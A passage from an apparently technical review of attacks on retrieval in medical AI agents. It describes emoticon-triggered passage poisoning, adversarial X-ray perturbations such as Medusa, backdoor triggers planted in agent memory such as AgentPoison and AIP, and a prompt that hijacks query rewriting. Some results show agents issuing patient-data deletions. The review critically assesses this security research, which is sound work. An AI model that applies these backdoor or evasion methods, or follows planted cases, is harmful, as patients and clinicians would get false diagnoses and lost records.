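This attack does need access to the store. Zhou and colleagues planted five passages containing the emoticon in each of three collections, which held 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, 8.8 million web passages and 3.3 million pieces of program code. The search returned five results per query. F1 scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 when the query contained the emoticon and were 0 when it did not. Because the numbers of planted passages and results were equal, F1 here is the share of results that were planted, so a score of 0.96 means that an average of 4.8 of the five results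 were planted.

The main experiments used eight copies of an emoticon, four at each end of both the query and the planted passages, although the paper's summary attributes the effect to a single emoticon. The single-emoticon test used only Contriever, a small encoder. In that test, one emoticon at the start of the query gave an F1 above 0.92 in every collection, while emoticons placed only at the end had little effect. About 83% of the 96 emoticons tested worked almost perfectly. The attack failed completely when the query and the passages contained different emoticons, so an attacker has to know or control which one appears in the query.

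Zhou and colleagues tested seven encoders and concluded that larger ones are more vulnerable. The four with more than seven billion parameters all scored 1.00, and the three with 110 to 124 million scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The difference is small and at the top of the scale, and the two groups also differ in design and training. The proposed explanation is that larger encoders produce longer embeddings, which give a small change more ways to spread, but no experiment isolated this effect. Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency for typing errors within one family of encoders. It would be premature for a hospital to choose a smaller encoder on this evidence.

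The explanation of why emoticons work at all is more convincing. Emoticons are rare in encoders' training text, so their tokens lie far from ordinary words but close to one another. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the queries' embeddings, the ordinary queries were widely spread and those with emoticons formed a tight cluster. Planted passages with the same emoticon presumably end up near that cluster.

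An emoticon in the query can still worsen search results when no passages have been planted, but the attacker cannot choose what is retrieved. Emoticons in the query lowered nDCG@10 on four further collections, two of them medical (NFCorpus and a set of research papers on COVID-19). A case store might also contain emoticons that no attacker planted, for example in patients' messages, and those records might then rank higher for a query with the same emoticon. Other rare strings, such as leftovers from a form template, could have the same effect. Emojis, the small coloured pictures, were much less effective than emoticons, possibly because the encoders' vocabularies already include the common ones.

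### Rewording medical questions

Studies of medical search have mostly tested changes that users make without meaning harm. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test set, and searched 14.9 million article records. They added unnecessary detail, made the wording more formal or more ambiguous, or put typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words.

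Across the collections tested, typing errors harmed embedding searches more than BM25, the word-matching method, while superfluous detail harmed BM25 more. On BioASQ, ambiguity and superfluous detail changed the results of two embedding searches only slightly, yet the language models gave far fewer correct answers. Superfluous detail also caused large drops in correct answers when the researchers skipped the search and gave the models only correct documents. An altered query reaches the language model as well as the encoder, so it can cause wrong answers even if the search returns the right cases. Anyone who measures an attack only by the final answers may therefore blame the search for an error that arose later.

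A medical search can still succeed when a query is completely reworded. *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a program that finds diagnosis codes. Its developers had ChatGPT rewrite the description of each code without using the original words, then used the rewritten descriptions as queries. The best version of the program was right for 79.86% of the queries in one dataset and 88.23% in another.

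An attacker may also be able to influence retrieval by changing a query's writing style. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a language model used retrieved worked examples to help it find errors in clinical notes. The examples resembled the new note in abbreviations and shorthand as well as in clinical content. This helped with the task, but it also suggests that rewriting a referral in another department's shorthand could bias the search towards that department's patients.

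### How foreign text could enter a clinical query

None of the attacks described here was carried out on a store of patient cases. Whether they would work in a clinic depends partly on who can write the query, and much of its text may come from people other than the doctor using the agent.

Referral letters are an obvious way to alter a query. Staff may paste a whole letter into the agent, or the system may import it automatically, so anyone who can change the letter before it arrives can add text to the query. An attacker can hide the added text from human readers by making it white on a white page, but a program that extracts the document's text will usually still pick it up.

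Patients can write to some clinics through online forms and messages. A patient who wants a particular drug would have reason to steer the agent towards cases in which doctors prescribed it. Others might do harm by accident. Zhou and colleagues expect users to copy text containing emoticons from social media, where an attacker can encourage the use of a particular one. In their survey, 32 volunteers rated emoticons as far less noticeable and less alarming than emojis or garbled text. However, the volunteers saw them in everyday paragraphs and program code, and an emoticon would look stranger in a cardiologist's letter.

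The third route is through the language model that many systems use to write the search query from the recent conversation, instead of searching with the user's own words. Garra and colleagues tested this with Open WebUI, a popular application for chatting with a collection of documents. They first sent a message that instructed the model to pass on the next message unchanged, and then sent the attack. All three top results were on the attacker's subject for 84.21% of the queries, compared with 96.32% when they switched query rewriting off. The test was fairly easy because the collection covered only two subjects, a novel and computer science. Still, it shows that text from earlier in a conversation can influence a search. In a clinical agent, that text could be a patient's message that the model read several steps earlier.

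GGPP also requires the attacker to know the encoder's weights and the text of both the target and the correct passage, though not the rest of the store. Patient records are confidential, so the attack is most plausible from an insider or against a store built from published case reports. Targeting a subject instead of a single record is much easier. Garra and colleagues had a language model write ten passages on their chosen subject, then used the average of the passages' embeddings as the target. With the right encoder, about 90 of the first 100 results concerned that subject. Similarly, an attacker might need to know only that the store contains heart attack cases, without seeing any of the records.

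Both methods calculate the addition for one exact query, which could be a serious obstacle in practice. An attacker who writes a referral letter does not know what a triage nurse will type above or below it, and every extra sentence changes the embedding. The length of clinical text is another obstacle. The experiments used short questions, and Garra and colleagues' additions were often longer than the question. Hu and colleagues computed an embedding by averaging the encoder's output over all tokens, so five tokens make up a fifth of the average for a 25-token question but only 1% for a 500-token letter, although they can also affect how the encoder processes the words around them. An attacker might therefore need an addition long enough to stand out in order to steer retrieval for a full patient description.

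## Altering a medical image used as the query

An agent that accepts an X-ray or a skin photograph as its query gives an attacker more ways to alter the query than an agent that accepts only text. To move a text embedding, the attacker has to swap whole tokens from a fixed list, which a reader may notice. In an image, the attacker can change a pixel's brightness by an amount too small to see, and an attacker who knows the encoder's weights can calculate which way to change every pixel at once.

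### How an image retrieves a text report

Systems that search text with an image often use a pair of encoders modelled on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder processes images and the other text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. After training, an X-ray showing pneumonia should have an embedding close to that of a report describing pneumonia. The system can then rank stored reports by their similarity to an image, as it would for a text query.

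In *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 15 million figures and their captions from biomedical articles. In a test that matched figures to 725,739 captions, the model ranked the correct caption first for more than 56% of figures and in the top five for more than 77%.

But even correct matches can have low similarity scores. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured this for ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in one space. Photographs had an average similarity of only 0.29 to their correct labels and 0.09 to random labels. An altered image can therefore be much closer to a text than any genuine picture of the same subject.

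### Why tiny changes add up

Attacks on images usually have a budget, $\varepsilon$, the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps, about 3% of the range.

Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the similarity to a chosen report changes with pixel value $i$, and $\delta_i$ the change to that value. For small changes, the similarity changes by about

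$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The attacker reaches the maximum by raising every value with a positive $g_i$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative $g_i$ by the same amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these encoders, has 150,528 values. If every $g_i$ had a magnitude of 0.0004, a budget of 2/255 could raise the similarity by about 0.47, although each value would contribute only about three millionths. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the similarity by about 0.001. In practice, the gradient changes as the image changes, so attacks recalculate it and take many small steps.

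Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered 100 photographs to match randomly chosen labels. The average similarity to the target label rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and to 0.92 with a budget of 8/255. Thermal images reached only 0.28 at 8/255, although every altered image still matched the wrong one of the two available labels. The lower similarity is possibly because thermal images have one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change. X-rays also have one channel, so they may be somewhat harder to alter than colour photographs.

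### Earlier attacks on image search

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes how to alter one picture so that it retrieves the results for another, whereas early attacks on image search tried to make a picture hard to find. The motive was privacy, as a user could search for a landmark by submitting an altered picture of a flower. The attack changed the flower to make its embedding more similar to the landmark's, with an optional penalty for changing it too much. On a collection of Paris photographs, the altered flower scored 40.1 out of 100 for retrieval quality, compared with 41.3 for the real query. On a network that had not been used to compute the changes, the altered flower scored 6.6, compared with 54.0 for the real query. Results also worsened when the search engine shrank the picture to a size that the attack had not accounted for.

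Zhang, Jha and colleagues found a similar limit when they altered images to match text. At 16/255, an image calculated on one encoder worked on related encoders 88–100% of the time, but on encoders from another architecture family at most 1% of the time. Calculating the change on one encoder from each family raised success to 100% on the ImageBind encoder and 90% on the AudioCLIP encoder. An attacker who does not know the target encoder can therefore use several public ones and hope that one is closely related to it. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, later cut success against ImageBind to near zero by cleaning the images with generative models.

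In a complete system, a wrong search result does not always produce a wrong answer. In *HV-Attack*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) altered the photographs in general-knowledge questions without changing the store. They knew the retriever's weights and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a retriever fine-tuned for the task, the share of questions for which the top five passages contained an answer fell from 74.6% to 31.8%. The share of exactly correct answers fell less, from 44.6% to 31.3%. That drop may overstate the danger, because the attack sent one altered copy of the photograph to the retriever and a different one to the model that wrote the answer. An attacker who submits a single file could not normally do this.

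### The loss that Medusa minimises

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes research on attacks against chest X-ray systems as comparatively limited. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that retrieve reports for an X-ray and then write a new report.

The attacker starts with a normal X-ray, its true report and $K$ reports of a disease that the patient does not have. Let $v$ be the embedding of the altered X-ray, $t$ that of the true report and $w_1,\dots,w_K$ those of the wrong ones. For one pair of encoders, the loss is

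$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(v,w_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(v,w_k)/\tau}+e^{\cos(v,t)/\tau}}$$

Each exponential turns a similarity into a positive weight. The numerator is the total weight of the wrong reports, and the denominator adds the weight of the true one, so the fraction is the wrong reports' share of the total. The loss approaches 0 as this share approaches 1. The program can lower the loss by moving the X-ray towards any of the wrong reports or away from the true one.

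The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Shang and colleagues set it to 0.07. Suppose the true report has a similarity of 0.30 and the only wrong report has 0.20. The wrong report's share is 19% and the loss is 1.64. If an alteration raises the wrong report's similarity to 0.40, its share rises to 81% and the loss drops to 0.21. With a single wrong report, the loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities, as in GGPP with $\lambda=1$. Using several wrong reports lets the program move towards whichever is easiest to reach.

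An attacker who lacks the retriever's weights cannot calculate $v$. Medusa therefore uses $m$ surrogate models, some medical and one general, and averages their losses. It also adds a penalty for changes that affect the surrogates differently. With $L_j$ as the loss on surrogate $j$, $g_j$ as the gradient of that loss with respect to the image embedding, and $\bar g$ as the average gradient, the program solves

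$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert g_j-\bar g\rVert^2\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

The penalty is zero when all the gradients are identical and grows as they diverge. Shang and colleagues set its weight, $\lambda$, to 0.1. They adapted it from invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours patterns which hold across datasets. The penalty should discourage changes that exploit a quirk of one surrogate in favour of changes that work similarly on all of them, which have a better chance against an unknown retriever.

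The program also holds back some surrogates. It first takes five steps on one group using the full objective, then 100 steps on the held-back group using only the average loss. Each step changes pixel values by up to 1/255, and the program trims any change that exceeds the budget.

Removing the penalty lowered success by 5 to 11 percentage points in all six combinations of retriever and report-writing model. Removing the general surrogate lowered success by 1 to 7 points. It is not obvious why the penalty helps. It affects only five of the 105 steps in the published algorithm. Also, rotating all the embeddings of one surrogate leaves its similarities unchanged but rotates its gradient, so two gradients can differ just because the models use different axes.

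### Results against three medical retrievers

The researchers took 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports, and chose only images that the system had classified as normal. The store held 1,000 reports of pneumonia and 1,000 normal reports, and each search returned five reports. The researchers paired each of three retrievers, PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP, with two generators, the general model LLaVA and its medical version, LLaVA-Med. The generators write a report from the image and the retrieved text. An attack succeeded if the new report indicated pneumonia.

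The table gives percentages for LLaVA-Med. The older attacks, ENS and SVRE, also calculate changes on several surrogates. The error rates without an attack come from a separate accuracy test.

| Retriever | Errors without an attack | Medusa, 2/255 | Older attacks, 2/255 | Medusa, 8/255 | Older attacks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 21.6 | 98 | 95–96 | 98 | 93–96 |
| MONET | 14.6 | 14 | 4 | 63 | 2 |
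| BiomedCLIP | 18.1 | 48 | 27–31 | 66 | 27–31 |

With LLaVA, Medusa's success rate at 8/255 was 90% on PMC-CLIP, 62% on MONET and 57% on BiomedCLIP. In a second task, where the goal was to make the system report oedema (a build-up of fluid), the success rates with LLaVA-Med on the same retrievers were 90%, 52% and 68%. The paper's summary gives an average success rate of over 90%, but only LLaVA-Med on the pneumonia task reached that average across the three retrievers, and only at 32/255, which allows changes of an eighth of the brightness range and can leave visible grain.

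The results for PMC-CLIP are poor evidence that Medusa's method matters, since the older attacks did almost as well with the smallest budget. Shang and colleagues' versions of ENS and SVRE only push an X-ray away from its true report, not towards pneumonia reports. But in a store with two kinds of report, an image that moves away from the normal ones can only move towards the pneumonia ones. Even a search that picked five reports at random would return at least one pneumonia report 97% of the time. A hospital's store would cover many conditions, so an attacker who wanted a particular false diagnosis would have to steer the search more precisely.

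Ordinary errors also complicate the comparison. Subtracting the table's error rates from the attack rates would not correct for them, because the table's rates come from a general accuracy test, whereas the attack used only images that the system had already classified as normal. Without an attack, the system should have reported pneumonia for almost none of those 100 images. Yet the older attacks' success rate on BiomedCLIP stayed between 25% and 31% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 16/255. A real attack should get stronger with a larger budget, so these results look more like a background rate of false alarms, perhaps because the generator's answers vary from run to run. Part of Medusa's 48% at 2/255 could have the same cause. Testing the same 100 images unaltered, and again with random noise of the same size, would have settled this, but Shang and colleagues report neither test.

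MONET provides the clearest evidence of a working attack. Medusa's success rate rose from 14% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 63% at 8/255, while the older attacks stayed at or below 5%. With 100 images, the margin of error on 63% is about 10 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference. The number of pneumonia reports among the search results also rose with the budget for both MONET and BiomedCLIP, so the alteration affected retrieval. It is unclear how much the altered image directly influenced the generator, because no test paired altered images with correct reports.

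### What counted as a false diagnosis

DeepSeek, a language model, classified each new report by whether it indicated pneumonia. The researchers compared its labels with the majority view of three medically trained annotators on 500 reports, half of them normal, and found 96.6% agreement. The published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek wrongly flagged about six of the 250 normal reports. This 2.4% error rate is far too low to account for Medusa's main results, but it about equals the older attacks' success rate on MONET.

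DeepSeek had to answer yes if a report contained any definite indication of the disease, even if the rest of the report contradicted it. One published example describes pneumonia in both lungs and then states that the lungs are clear. Another, written for a normal X-ray, mentions a pacemaker and an old fracture of the upper arm, presumably copied from other patients' reports. A doctor who read either report closely would have reason to distrust it, but a program that extracted only the diagnosis would probably miss the problem.

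### How unknown the retrievers were

Shang and colleagues call the attack black-box because, by their account, the surrogates differ from the retrievers in architecture and training data. However, the architectures they list for all three retrievers differ from the developers' descriptions. They list a vision transformer as PMC-CLIP's image encoder, but *PMC-CLIP* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. They list a ResNet-50 for MONET, but Hugging Face's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* page describes a vision transformer trained on 105,550 skin images. For BiomedCLIP, they list a larger image encoder than any that Zhang, Xu and colleagues had tried.

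The training data may overlap too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that MedCLIP, one of the surrogates, was trained partly on MIMIC-CXR. Shang and colleagues used the same collection to adapt MONET, and took the attacked X-rays and some of the stored reports from it. Their description of the surrogates is ambiguous, as one passage could mean that the retrievers served as surrogates for one another. Similarity between models can determine whether an altered image works at all, so a hospital with a different encoder cannot estimate its own risk from these figures.

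### Who would alter an X-ray

Medusa does not require access to the case store. The stored reports are genuine, so checking who wrote them would not reveal the attack. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses a different attack, in which the attacker plants false material in the store. The system Medusa attacks searches with only the image, so text that staff add does not disrupt the attack's calculation, as it would if the query were a referral letter. Cleaning the image before the search reduces Medusa's success but does not eliminate it.

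The attacker must change the file before it reaches the agent. A patient could do this with a scan brought from another clinic, but altering an X-ray taken in the hospital would usually require access to the hospital's computer systems. The alteration must also survive if the image is converted or shrunk. X-rays are often several thousand pixels wide, and Tolias and colleagues' results suggest that the attack could lose much of its effect if the attacker does not know the image's final size.

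Shang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud as a motive. Someone might fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim compensation from a hospital, or use a false diagnosis to obtain an insurance payment. An almost invisible change to the X-ray suits the first plan, because a human expert who checked it later would confirm that the lungs were healthy. For the second, submitting another patient's pneumonia X-ray could be simpler, although a comparison with the claimant's earlier scans might expose it.

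All these tests were designed to turn a normal result into a diagnosis of disease. An attacker could also reverse the loss, pulling an X-ray that shows pneumonia towards normal reports, so that a sick patient might go untreated. Shang and colleagues did not test this, and the success rate could be quite different because the generator would still receive an image with visible signs of disease.

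## Planted cases that wait for a trigger in the query

An attacker who can both alter queries and write to the case store can plant poisoned cases that the search retrieves only when a query contains a trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The agent works normally on queries without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the attack.

Chen and colleagues published AgentPoison in 2024 and describe it as the first backdoor attack on agents that retrieve past cases. The problem part of each poisoned case is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted. The solution part is the example the attacker wants the agent to copy. The attacker must know the encoder's weights and be able to add a few records, but does not have to retrain or alter any model.

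Like AgentPoison, the emoticon attack puts the same string in the query and the planted passages, but it uses strings that happen to be rare instead of calculating a trigger.

### Moving triggered queries to an empty region

Let $q_1,\dots,q_m$ be a sample of ordinary queries, $t$ the trigger and $q_j\oplus t$ the query $q_j$ with the trigger inserted. A clustering program first sorts the embeddings of the stored problem parts into $N$ groups with centres $c_1,\dots,c_N$. With $E$ as the encoder, the uniqueness loss is

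$$L_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N m}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-c_n\rVert$$

This is the average distance between the triggered queries and the centres, with a minus sign in front. Making the loss smaller therefore moves triggered queries away from ordinary ones. The compactness loss is

$$L_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-\bar e\rVert,\qquad \bar e=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}E(q_j\oplus t)$$

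Here $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the triggered queries, so a smaller loss means their embeddings lie closer together. The program looks for the trigger that minimizes $L_{\text{uni}}+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the second term.

Plotted in two dimensions, the embeddings of ordinary queries form loose groups, with questions about chest pain in one area and questions about laboratory tests in another. Adding a random word to each query moves its embedding slightly, so the queries stay scattered among the genuine cases. Adding a well-chosen trigger moves them all to the same area, away from the genuine cases. The poisoned cases are already there because they contain the trigger too.

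Two poisoned cases can be enough. Suppose that every text with the trigger, including the poisoned cases, lies within 10° of a central direction, and that no genuine case lies within 40° of it. Any triggered query is then at most 20° from each poisoned case and at least 30° from every genuine one. With $k=2$, the agent retrieves only the two poisoned cases, whatever the query was originally about. In general, this works if the nearest genuine case is more than three times as far from the central direction as the farthest text with the trigger.

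The number of genuine cases does not affect this calculation, as long as none of them lies near the cluster. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with *MemPoison*, a later attack that relies on the same geometry. They enlarged an agent's memory from 1,000 to 7,000 ordinary records, and their single planted record still ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries.

The same gap protects ordinary queries. A query at least 40° from the central direction is at least 30° from both poisoned cases, so any genuine case within 30° of it ranks higher. Without a trigger, an attacker would need poisoned cases near all the queries they wanted to affect, and those cases could turn up in other people's results.

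The two losses encourage such a gap but do not guarantee it. The uniqueness loss averages the distances to all the centres, so a cluster can score well even if it is right next to one of them. The loss also measures straight-line distance, whereas the search compares directions. If the encoder's vectors vary in length, a trigger could lower the loss partly by making the vectors longer, which does not affect the ranking. Evaluators should therefore test on a working agent whether a trigger separates the two kinds of query.

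### Keeping the text fluent and the example persuasive

Two constraints limit the choice of trigger. The text must stay fluent, so the program uses a small language model, GPT-2, to calculate how predictable the query is with the trigger in it, and favours replacements that make it more predictable. The planted example must also stay persuasive, so the program estimates how likely the agent's language model is to produce the chosen action after reading the triggered query and the poisoned cases. An attacker who cannot see the model's probabilities can run the model repeatedly and count how often the action appears.

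A language model generates phrases related to the agent's task as starting points for the trigger. The program then uses gradients to find better tokens, as GGPP does, and keeps the replacements that lower the combined loss without violating the constraints. The trigger can go anywhere in the query.

Chen and colleagues wrote the solution part in two ways. For EHRAgent, they replaced the correct solution with a harmful one. For a driving agent, they took genuine examples in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger, so that the language model would associate the trigger with stopping. They did not test this second method on EHRAgent, but a medical version might use real heart attack cases in which clot-dissolving drugs were appropriate, with a few odd words added to the description as the trigger. Checking the diagnosis and treatment in such a record would reveal nothing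 wrong.

### Results on EHRAgent in 2024

For the EHRAgent test, the memory held 700 solved questions. Chen and colleagues added two poisoned records, used a two-token trigger and drew 100 test questions from the benchmark. They report a poisoning rate below 0.1% in their summary, but two records among 702 is nearly 0.3%. The table shows percentages, with the unattacked agent's accuracy in brackets.

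| Language model | Encoder | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DPR | 98.9 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 72.9 (73.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | REALM | 97.9 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 74.8 (71.6) |
| Llama 3 | DPR | 100.0 | 21.5 | 65.6 | 41.0 (37.7) |
| Llama 3 | REALM | 96.7 | 7.7 | 68.9 | 34.4 (32.8) |

DPR is a contrastive encoder, trained on matching and non-matching pairs of texts. REALM's developers trained its encoder together with a language model. With either encoder, the search returned only poisoned cases for almost every triggered query.

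With GPT-3.5 and DPR, the agent then nearly always proposed deleting the patient's data, but only 58.3% of the queries ended in a deletion command. The safety filters built into agents, which Chen and colleagues mention when discussing their end-to-end rates, may be one reason for the gap. Another possible reason is that EHRAgent has to turn its reasoning into code, and a step may be lost in the process.

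Llama 3 rarely proposed the deletion in its reasoning, even though DPR retrieved only poisoned cases every time. So even when the search is completely compromised, the language model may not follow the planted example in the expected way. Llama 3 was still unsafe despite its low ASR-a. ASR-a and ASR-t cover the same queries here because ASR-r was 100%, and at least 44% of those queries ended in a deletion command without the expected proposal in the reasoning, perhaps because the model went straight to the code. A monitor that looked only for the proposal would have missed at least two thirds of the deletions.

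Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall noticeably. In three of the four combinations, it was slightly higher with the poisoned cases, probably by chance. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so this test could not detect a small loss.

AgentPoison's advantage over earlier methods depended on the encoder. With GPT-3.5 and DPR, the older corpus poisoning attack achieved an ASR-r of 96.9%, almost as high as AgentPoison's, although ACC fell to 67.9%. With REALM, corpus poisoning's ASR-r was only 61.5%.

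### What each part of the method contributes

Chen and colleagues also removed the losses and constraints one at a time. These are the results for EHRAgent with GPT-3.5 and DPR.

| Version | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.9 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Without the uniqueness loss | 65.6 | 88.5 | 37.7 | 65.6 |
| Without the compactness loss | 82.0 | 93.4 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
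| Without the persuasiveness constraint | 90.2 | 96.7 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
| Without the fluency constraint | 95.4 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |

The uniqueness loss mattered most for retrieval. Removing it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about 7 points. This is consistent with the triggered cluster overlapping ordinary queries, which would make some of those queries retrieve poisoned cases. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy depends more on compactness, but removing the uniqueness loss lowered accuracy more than removing the compactness loss did for all three agents they tested.

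Removing the persuasiveness constraint unexpectedly raised the share of queries that ended in a deletion command from 58.3% to 83.6%, a difference too large to attribute to chance with this many questions. The constraint rewards the proposal in the reasoning, which nearly always appeared anyway, so it may have favoured triggers that were worse at producing the command itself. It did help against the question-answering agent in the same study, where removing it lowered the end-to-end rate from 58.6% to 45.9%.

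The fluency constraint made the attack harder to notice but somewhat less effective. Removing it nearly doubled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Chen and colleagues included the constraint partly to get past perplexity filters.

They also state that the attack works with a single poisoned record and a single-token trigger, but their experiments varied these two numbers separately. One record with a four-token trigger gave an average ASR-r of 62.0%, and 32 records with a one-token trigger gave 79.0%. Accuracy on ordinary queries stayed above 90% in both tests, which suggests that the tests used the driving agent, since EHRAgent never scored that high.

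The trigger in the query does not have to match the one in the poisoned cases exactly. When the researchers altered only the query's trigger on EHRAgent, ASR-r was still 90.3% with three random letters inserted and 93.0% with an extra word inserted.

### Triggers on other encoders

An attacker may not know which encoder the agent uses. Chen and colleagues calculated triggers on each of five public encoders and tested them on the other four and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose weights are not public. They report that the triggers generally transferred well, including on EHRAgent, and best between encoders with similar training.

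By contrast, the additions that Garra and colleagues calculated without access to the store hardly ever worked on another encoder when they could not use words related to the target. One likely reason for the difference is that AgentPoison puts the same string in the query and in the poisoned cases. Most encoders rate two texts as somewhat more similar if they share an unusual phrase, even one calculated for a different encoder.

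Wang and colleagues moved their own triggers between eight encoders and found that the attack tended to work better when the target encoder gave high similarities to random pairs of texts. Li and colleagues found that the same property predicted which encoders were sensitive to synonyms and misspellings, so a hospital may want to check for it before choosing an encoder. The evidence for a link with triggers is limited, though, because it comes from only eight encoders.

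### Newer language models in 2026

AgentPoison's 2024 results come from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are old models, so they are weak evidence of how current models respond to poisoned cases. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* while testing a defence called DREAM. They used EHRAgent with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted four records by default. One set of questions concerned MIMIC-III and the other eICU, a database of intensive-care records from many US hospitals.

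Without a defence, ASR-r was 100% on both databases for both language models and both encoders. The later stages varied, as these percentages show.

| Language model and encoder | eICU, ASR-a | eICU, ASR-t | MIMIC-III, ASR-a | MIMIC-III, ASR-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, DPR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, REALM | 100 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 23.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DPR | 83.3 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 37.5 |
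| Claude Haiku 4.5, REALM | 86.1 | 59.9 | 72.1 | 13.3 |

The search remained vulnerable despite two more years of progress in language models, as expected, because the language model takes no part in ranking the cases. That progress did not reliably prevent the harmful action either. GPT-5.4-mini did worse than GPT-3.5 had in 2024, at least with DPR, although the two studies used different questions and numbers of planted records.

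The low end-to-end rates on MIMIC-III with REALM are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini received only poisoned cases with either encoder, but its rate was 100% with DPR and 23% with REALM. The trigger could be responsible, since it reaches the language model as part of the query and an attacker normally calculates a different one for each encoder. The number of questions may also matter. The REALM percentages fit totals of 187 questions for eICU and 165 for MIMIC-III, while those for Claude Haiku 4.5 with DPR fit totals as small as 24 and 16.

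Liu and colleagues compared their defence with an undefended agent under attack, but not with an unattacked agent. They therefore confirmed that triggered queries still retrieve poisoned cases, but not that the poisoning leaves ordinary queries unaffected.

### How a trigger could reach a clinician's query

In all these experiments, the researchers inserted the trigger themselves. The trigger that Chen and colleagues calculated for EHRAgent had nothing to do with hospital records, and a clinician would be unlikely to type it by accident. An insider could type it, but someone allowed to query the database might be able to request the harmful action directly. The trigger would mainly help them disguise the request as a routine question.

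To affect other people's queries, the attacker needs text that those people will add without examining it closely. *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) hid the trigger in an instruction template, which is reusable text that users put in front of their question to get better answers. People share such templates on sites like GitHub and Reddit. Doctors already share templates for clinical notes, so a shared template for an agent would not look unusual.

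The attack works only when the template is used with a subject the attacker has chosen. In the medical example, the template asks for affordable treatments. The system retrieves planted documents when the question is about a parasite infection, but genuine ones when it is about kidney disease. A user could therefore try the template on several subjects and see only genuine documents.

Chaturvedi and colleagues built the attack in three stages. A language model first wrote a short phrase that was unusual but sounded natural, and worked it into both the template and the planted documents. It then reworded the users' likely questions in many ways, so that the attack would not depend on exact wording. Finally, a genetic algorithm swapped words for synonyms at random, combined the best versions and repeated the process. Unlike AgentPoison, this method does not need gradients from the encoder.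 Each version's score was

$$f=\lambda_1 f_1-\lambda_2 f_2+\lambda_3 f_3$$

All three terms are average cosine similarities between documents and a query that includes the template. The first compares planted documents with questions on the chosen subject, the second compares genuine documents with the same questions, and the third compares genuine documents with questions on other subjects. A high score means that, with the template in the query, the system retrieves planted documents for the chosen subject and still retrieves genuine ones for other subjects.

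The test of AIP used MedSquad, a collection of 12,800 medical questions and answers, with five planted documents and a search that returned five results. An attack counted as successful if the system recommended the attacker's chosen drug. AIP succeeded for 95.23% of the targeted questions, averaged over three templates that each promoted a different drug. Four older attacks succeeded for between 0% and 28.57%, and AIP without its genetic algorithm succeeded for 71.42%.

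The system answered 60.32% of questions on other subjects correctly with the template and the planted documents, compared with 44.43% before the attack. The template's fuller wording probably explains the improvement, because the questions behind the earlier figure contained only a keyword such as "cost-effective". The improvement would still give users a reason to keep the template. Accuracy on other subjects also depended on how the search measured similarity. In one test, it was 66.7% with the dot product and 33.3% with cosine similarity, although the attack succeeded every time with either measure.

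Retrieving more documents did not stop the attack. With one template, it succeeded for 90.47% of questions when the search returned three documents and for 100% when it returned five, ten or twenty. When the search returned twenty, at least fifteen were genuine, but the language model still recommended the attacker's drug. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 also followed the planted documents every time, and Gemini did so for 80.95% of questions.

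Users may edit a template before they use it. Changing one random word lowered the attack's success rate on MedSquad from 95.23% to 83.33%, and changing five lowered it to 76.29%. The attack also sometimes failed when the user's question asked for a "medicine" instead of a "medication" or "treatment".

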